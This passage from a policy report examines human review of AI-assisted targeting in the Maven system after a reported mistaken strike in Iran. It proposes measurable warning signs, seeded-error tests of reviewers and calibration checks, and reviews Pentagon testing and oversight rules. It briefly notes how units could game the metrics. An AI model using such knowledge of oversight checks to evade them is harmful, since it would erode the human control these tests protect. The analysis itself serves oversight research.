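| Near misses that change nothing | Patriot's reported near misses in 1991 | Safety staff, commanders | The existing check worked as intended | Unknown |
| Users who seldom train with suppliers of the picture | The Gettysburg's seven days with its group out of 45 | Exercise planners | They work together every day anyway | Unknown |

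There was some public evidence of three of these signs before the strike, but none of the two that later accounts connect to Minab. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reports a preliminary military finding that Central Command officers created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Someone following the press in early 2026 would have worried about a classifier making errors in bad weather rather than about an old database entry. The list is therefore mainly useful to people inside the military.

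The precedents are strong for missing links and too little joint training, which inquiries tied directly to shootdowns. They are weaker for old evidence, because a radar updates a track within seconds, and weaker still for confidence scores, which do not appear in the accounts of the Patriot cases.

### Measuring the signs

A program office can count its unresolved identification faults and track how long each has been open. The total is a poor guide by itself, because a team that looks harder will find more faults. On the Gettysburg, the danger grew when a new watch took over without knowing that IFF was unreliable, so testers could also ask a sample of users which faults currently affect their work. If Maven's vision models often mistook water tankers for launchers, for example, an analyst who knew this would check a reported launcher more carefully.

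Software can find double identities by listing records within, say, 100 meters of each other that have incompatible labels, such as "barracks" and "clinic." It can also list labels that have changed more than once in a month. It should separately count reused record numbers, which may have misled the crew of the Vincennes.

The loss of a second source would show up more reliably in the share of approved targets whose labels rest on at least two original observations from different kinds of sensor than in the number of feeds connected to the map, because several feeds can draw on the same satellite. Calculating this share requires a record of the observations behind every label, and being unable to calculate it would itself be a warning.

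To check whether the map leaves out contrary reports, an auditor could draw 200 targets at random, search the government's other databases for each place, and count the contradictions that the map did not show. Finding none would be only partly reassuring. If 1.5 percent of all targets had a hidden contradiction, a sample of 200 would still include none of them about 5 percent of the time. On a list of 13,000 targets, the number struck in Iran, 1.5 percent is 195 places.

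A record's age is easy to misread because each edit gives it a newer date. Auditors can instead measure the gap between the latest edit and the latest original observation. A file edited last week whose newest image dates from 2013 has a gap of more than twelve years. Auditors should compare gaps within one type of site, since a runway is less likely than an office building to have changed owners.

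If the platform logs each decision, approval times and rejections are probably the easiest of these figures to collect and among the hardest to interpret. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 labels in each of two weeks. In the first week, ten labels are wrong and the reviewers catch two. In the second week, two are wrong and they catch both. The log records two rejections each week, although the reviewers missed eight wrong labels in the first week and none in the second.

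Checking confidence scores against accuracy requires confirmed cases, and the way analysts choose them can create a false trend. If analysts begin sending only doubtful labels for confirmation, measured accuracy will fall even though the classifier has not changed. Confirming a small random sample of labels every week, sorted by sensor and region, avoids this. The sample should include labels on objects that nobody proposed to attack, because reviewers never see the errors among them.

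Recall time runs from when an analyst corrects a label until every list, slide and allied network has the correction. The slowest copies matter most, and the median delay can be short even when they are very late. If 95 of 100 copies update within a minute and the other five take three days, the median is under a minute. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, American forces would strike about 1,000 targets in those three days.

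The last two signs depend on records that a unit may not keep. A near miss in targeting might be a strike that someone stopped at the last moment because the site turned out to be a school. Safety staff could count how many near misses led to a changed rule, record or model within 30 days. A unit that reports no near misses may be careful, or its people may be afraid to report them. For joint practice, exercise planners could count the days a targeting cell spent working through deliberately inserted errors with the people who maintain its database and build its vision models, which would be a much better measure than attendance at a software course.

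### Seeding a review queue with known errors

Reviewers' rejection rates are much more informative when testers know how many errors the reviewers should have found. Testers can add cases with known wrong labels to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

For example, a tester inserts 50 wrong labels and the reviewers reject 40 of them. The estimated catch rate is 80 percent. The usual approximate margin of error, at 95 percent confidence, is

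margin = 1.96 × √( p (1 − p) / n )

where p is the catch rate and n is the number of seeded cases. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the margin is 11 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 69 and 91 percent.

That range is wide but still useful. If the reviewers also rejected 30 real labels that later proved wrong, an 80 percent catch rate implies about 37 or 38 real errors, of which 7 or 8 got through. At the ends of the range, about 3 or about 14 would have gotten through. These estimates assume that real errors are as easy to catch as seeded ones, and they ignore chance variation in the number caught.

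More cases narrow the margin slowly:

| Seeded cases | Margin at an 80% catch rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 points |
| 50 | ±11 points |
| 250 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

Fifty test cases are enough to detect that reviewers catch almost nothing, but too few to track small changes. If the true catch rate fell from 80 to 70 percent between two 50-case tests, the difference would be statistically significant only about one time in five.

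The formula also fails at the extremes. If the reviewers catch all 50, it gives a margin of zero, but they could still be missing up to about 6 percent of errors. A team with that miss rate would catch all 50 about one time in twenty.

Cases reviewed by the same person are not fully independent either. If five analysts handle ten cases each, and each analyst's results have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the 50 cases give only about as much information as 26 independent ones. The margin then grows from 11 to 15 points. Spreading the cases over more analysts gives a more precise estimate for the same effort.

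A high catch rate proves little if the reviewers reject everything, so the tester also has to record how often they reject correct labels. The choice of seeded errors matters even more. A stadium labeled as an airfield is too easy to catch. Better seeds would copy errors that have already happened, such as a school inside what used to be a military fence, with a newer image available to any reviewer who asks for one. The test would then measure whether reviewers look for evidence beyond the folder, but not how they would handle a kind of error nobody has thought of.

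No seeded label should be able to reach a weapon. The test is safest in a copy of the queue with no connection to strike planning. Reviewers who know they are working in a copy may take more care than usual, so real and copied cases should look alike on screen. Inserting errors into the live system would be more realistic, but someone would have to remove them in time, and whether that would happen is one of the things in doubt.

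Testing 50 extra cases would take only 70 person-hours, or three and a half hours for each of the cell's 20 people, at the 84 person-minutes per target calculated earlier. But the cell would have to repeat the test whenever the software changed substantially. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven during the war with Iran. A catch rate measured with one language model's summaries might not hold with another's.

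### Hindsight and units without accidents

People who know how an accident ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Hawley thought this hindsight bias had affected the Army's judgment of the crew that killed Lieutenant White. The ten signs are open to the same objection because they come from cases that ended badly. Each sign appears in at least one of those cases, whether or not it contributed to the outcome.

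Coincidence can produce a convincing list of warning signs. If ten signs that have nothing to do with accidents are each present in 30 percent of units, the chance that a particular sign appears in both of two accidents is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. If the signs occur independently, the chance that at least one of the ten appears in both is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61 percent, so an investigator would probably find a shared sign that had nothing to do with either accident.

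Even when a warning sign really raises the risk, a unit that shows it will usually not make a mistaken strike. For example, if 300 of 1,000 units showed a sign that tripled the yearly chance of a mistaken strike from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, those 300 would average about 1.8 mistaken strikes a year, and the other 700 would average 1.4. About 298 of the 300 units would get through the year without a mistaken strike, and 44 percent of the mistakes would happen in units without the sign. A commander would be wrong to punish a unit for showing the sign, but a threefold risk still justifies a check that takes a few hours.

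The Red Sea campaign provides a little evidence about how well a single warning sign predicts accidents. The IFF fault was reported across the fleet, but it is known to have preceded only one shootdown of a friendly jet. Combinations of signs, such as a known fault and a watch team that has not heard about it, may predict accidents better than single signs do, but testing this requires far more data.

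Researchers could get that data by matching each mistaken strike with, say, four ordinary ones by the same command, in the same week and against the same type of target. People who did not know which strike had gone wrong would look for the signs, using only records made before the attack. This would remove much of the hindsight bias. If a sign appeared before 60 percent of mistaken strikes and 30 percent of ordinary ones, about 26 mistaken strikes and 104 ordinary ones would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing ten signs at once would require more strikes, because some signs could seem predictive by chance.

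The military has the records for such a study, or could start keeping them. Studying strikes that were called off would also help, since they are probably more common than mistaken strikes and the people involved can still explain what made them doubt the label.

The losses of American jets over Kuwait and near Oman in 2026 would test these warning signs better than Minab. Minab can't be an independent test, because anyone listing the signs now already knows what reportedly went wrong there. For the jet losses, researchers could record which signs they expect before the full findings come out, then count how many the investigators report. Two cases would prove little, and the Oman loss may not involve ground or ship crews at all, but the list would need revision if the expected signs didn't appear in either case.

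If commanders used the signs to grade units, the units would also have a reason to game them. Analysts who know that a low rejection rate looks bad can reject a few easy cases each day, and a unit can keep its near-miss count down by not reporting near misses. Seeded errors are harder to game, as long as reviewers can't recognize them.

### Testing, audit and incident-reporting rules

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, as Human Rights Watch pointed out after the Minab strike. That duty applies whether or not software proposed the target, but it doesn't specify how accurate a classifier must be. Congress and the Pentagon have more specific rules on AI, many of which are not yet in full effect.

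The main new requirement is section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law. The section directs the secretary of defense to create a team to assess and oversee AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives deadlines of June 2026 for the team and June 2027 for a department-wide framework with performance standards and testing procedures. The framework is due about 16 months after the war with Iran began. The team must assess major AI systems by 2028 and will close by 2030, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

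Two other sections may affect Maven sooner, through its suppliers. Lawfare reports that section 6602 requires each intelligence agency, which includes the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that produces Maven's vision models, to track the efficacy and safety of its AI systems, and that section 6603 calls for testing standards based on risk. If the agency tracks efficacy by comparing labels with confirmed results, it could detect falling accuracy, although the public might never see the figures. Section 1061 gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, but it may not cover a platform on which people approve each target.

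Incident reporting is further behind. A subcommittee draft of the fiscal 2027 law, published by the House Armed Services Committee, would create a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The lawyer Brown's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* calls the proposal groundbreaking, which suggests that the department had no comparable program. Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* says the program would combine incident reports with protected disclosure. That protection could bring in reports of near misses that people now keep to themselves. The law firm also warns that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models if the government reports the models' weaknesses widely. Because the text is only a subcommittee draft, it doesn't oblige anyone to report anything. It also includes a framework for deploying AI models faster.

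The Pentagon's Responsible AI policy dates from ethical principles adopted in 2020. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes how a central AI office writes the guidance and the services and agencies carry it out. In January 2026 a new strategy put more weight on speed. Under that strategy, Responsible AI means using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. By February the department had reported 378 uses of AI.

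The central office has had trouble keeping up with them. Its Responsible AI program had filled three of ten authorized positions as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports from the same GAO study that the council that coordinates the policy has no charter and did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they had during that gap. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on the council and the staffing. In August 2025, it had moved the AI office down a level, so the office's chief no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary.

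GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four respondents said that no requirement for their system matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected cases can't show how common these problems are among the 378. But without continuous monitoring, nobody would notice a classifier's accuracy falling until something went wrong.

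#### Official testers and Maven

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) leads the Pentagon's independent weapons testing office, which Congress created in 1983 after a series of scandals over poorly tested weapons. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the 173 systems under its oversight on September 30, 2025. The list includes Patriot and Aegis but not the Maven Smart System. The report also has no chapter on Maven and does not include it among the evaluations the office completed that year.

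Maven's absence from the list is odd, because a system can qualify by attracting strong interest from Congress or the department, or by providing a critical warfighting capability, and Maven arguably does both. The list predates the order to make Maven a program of record, so the testers may have added it since. Other offices may also have tested Maven in secret. One inspector general's report on Project Maven, described by MeriTalk, examined how officials monitored its contracts, not whether its labels are right.

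Being on the list doesn't guarantee adequate testing either. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. One reason for the shortfalls was that units had received systems before any operational test. The office rated four of 11 systems (36 percent) operationally effective, compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. With so few systems, a rate that low would occur by chance about one year in five.

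#### Cuts and additions since 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganization that reduced DOT&E's authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30, according to a letter from two lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The order also ended contractor support, and for about two months some staff could not access the central store of test data. GAO found that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight," as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

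The office has since recovered slightly. The team breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* adds up to 30 positions in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programs.

The number of systems under DOT&E oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. That probably overstates the loss, because DOT&E says it merged some entries and released others from only one kind of testing. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 of about 110 fast-track programs were under oversight in February 2026, even though the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more of them.

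By the end of July 2026 the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. Air Force Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes the lawmakers' demand for an explanation. The removal makes the first sign in the table harder for outsiders to see, because the reports were a regular public source on unresolved faults in systems such as Patriot and Aegis.

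Congress has pushed in the other direction. The fiscal 2026 law requires the secretary to request enough money for the testers to do their job. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for updating test policy, including involving testers earlier and getting continuing input from users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not acted on any of the 13, according to the lawmakers' letter.

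Plans at DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, could make several of the signs measurable. The office wants to build diagnostics into software, collect performance data from systems already in use, and study operators' workload and fatigue. If Maven came under its oversight, the same diagnostics could record approval times, rejections and the speed of corrections. The office would need enough staff to read the results.

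*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing argued that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. A seeded-error test would measure what share of planted errors human reviewers catch. Public summaries of section 1533 don't mention such a test, but the testing procedures due in June 2027 could include one.
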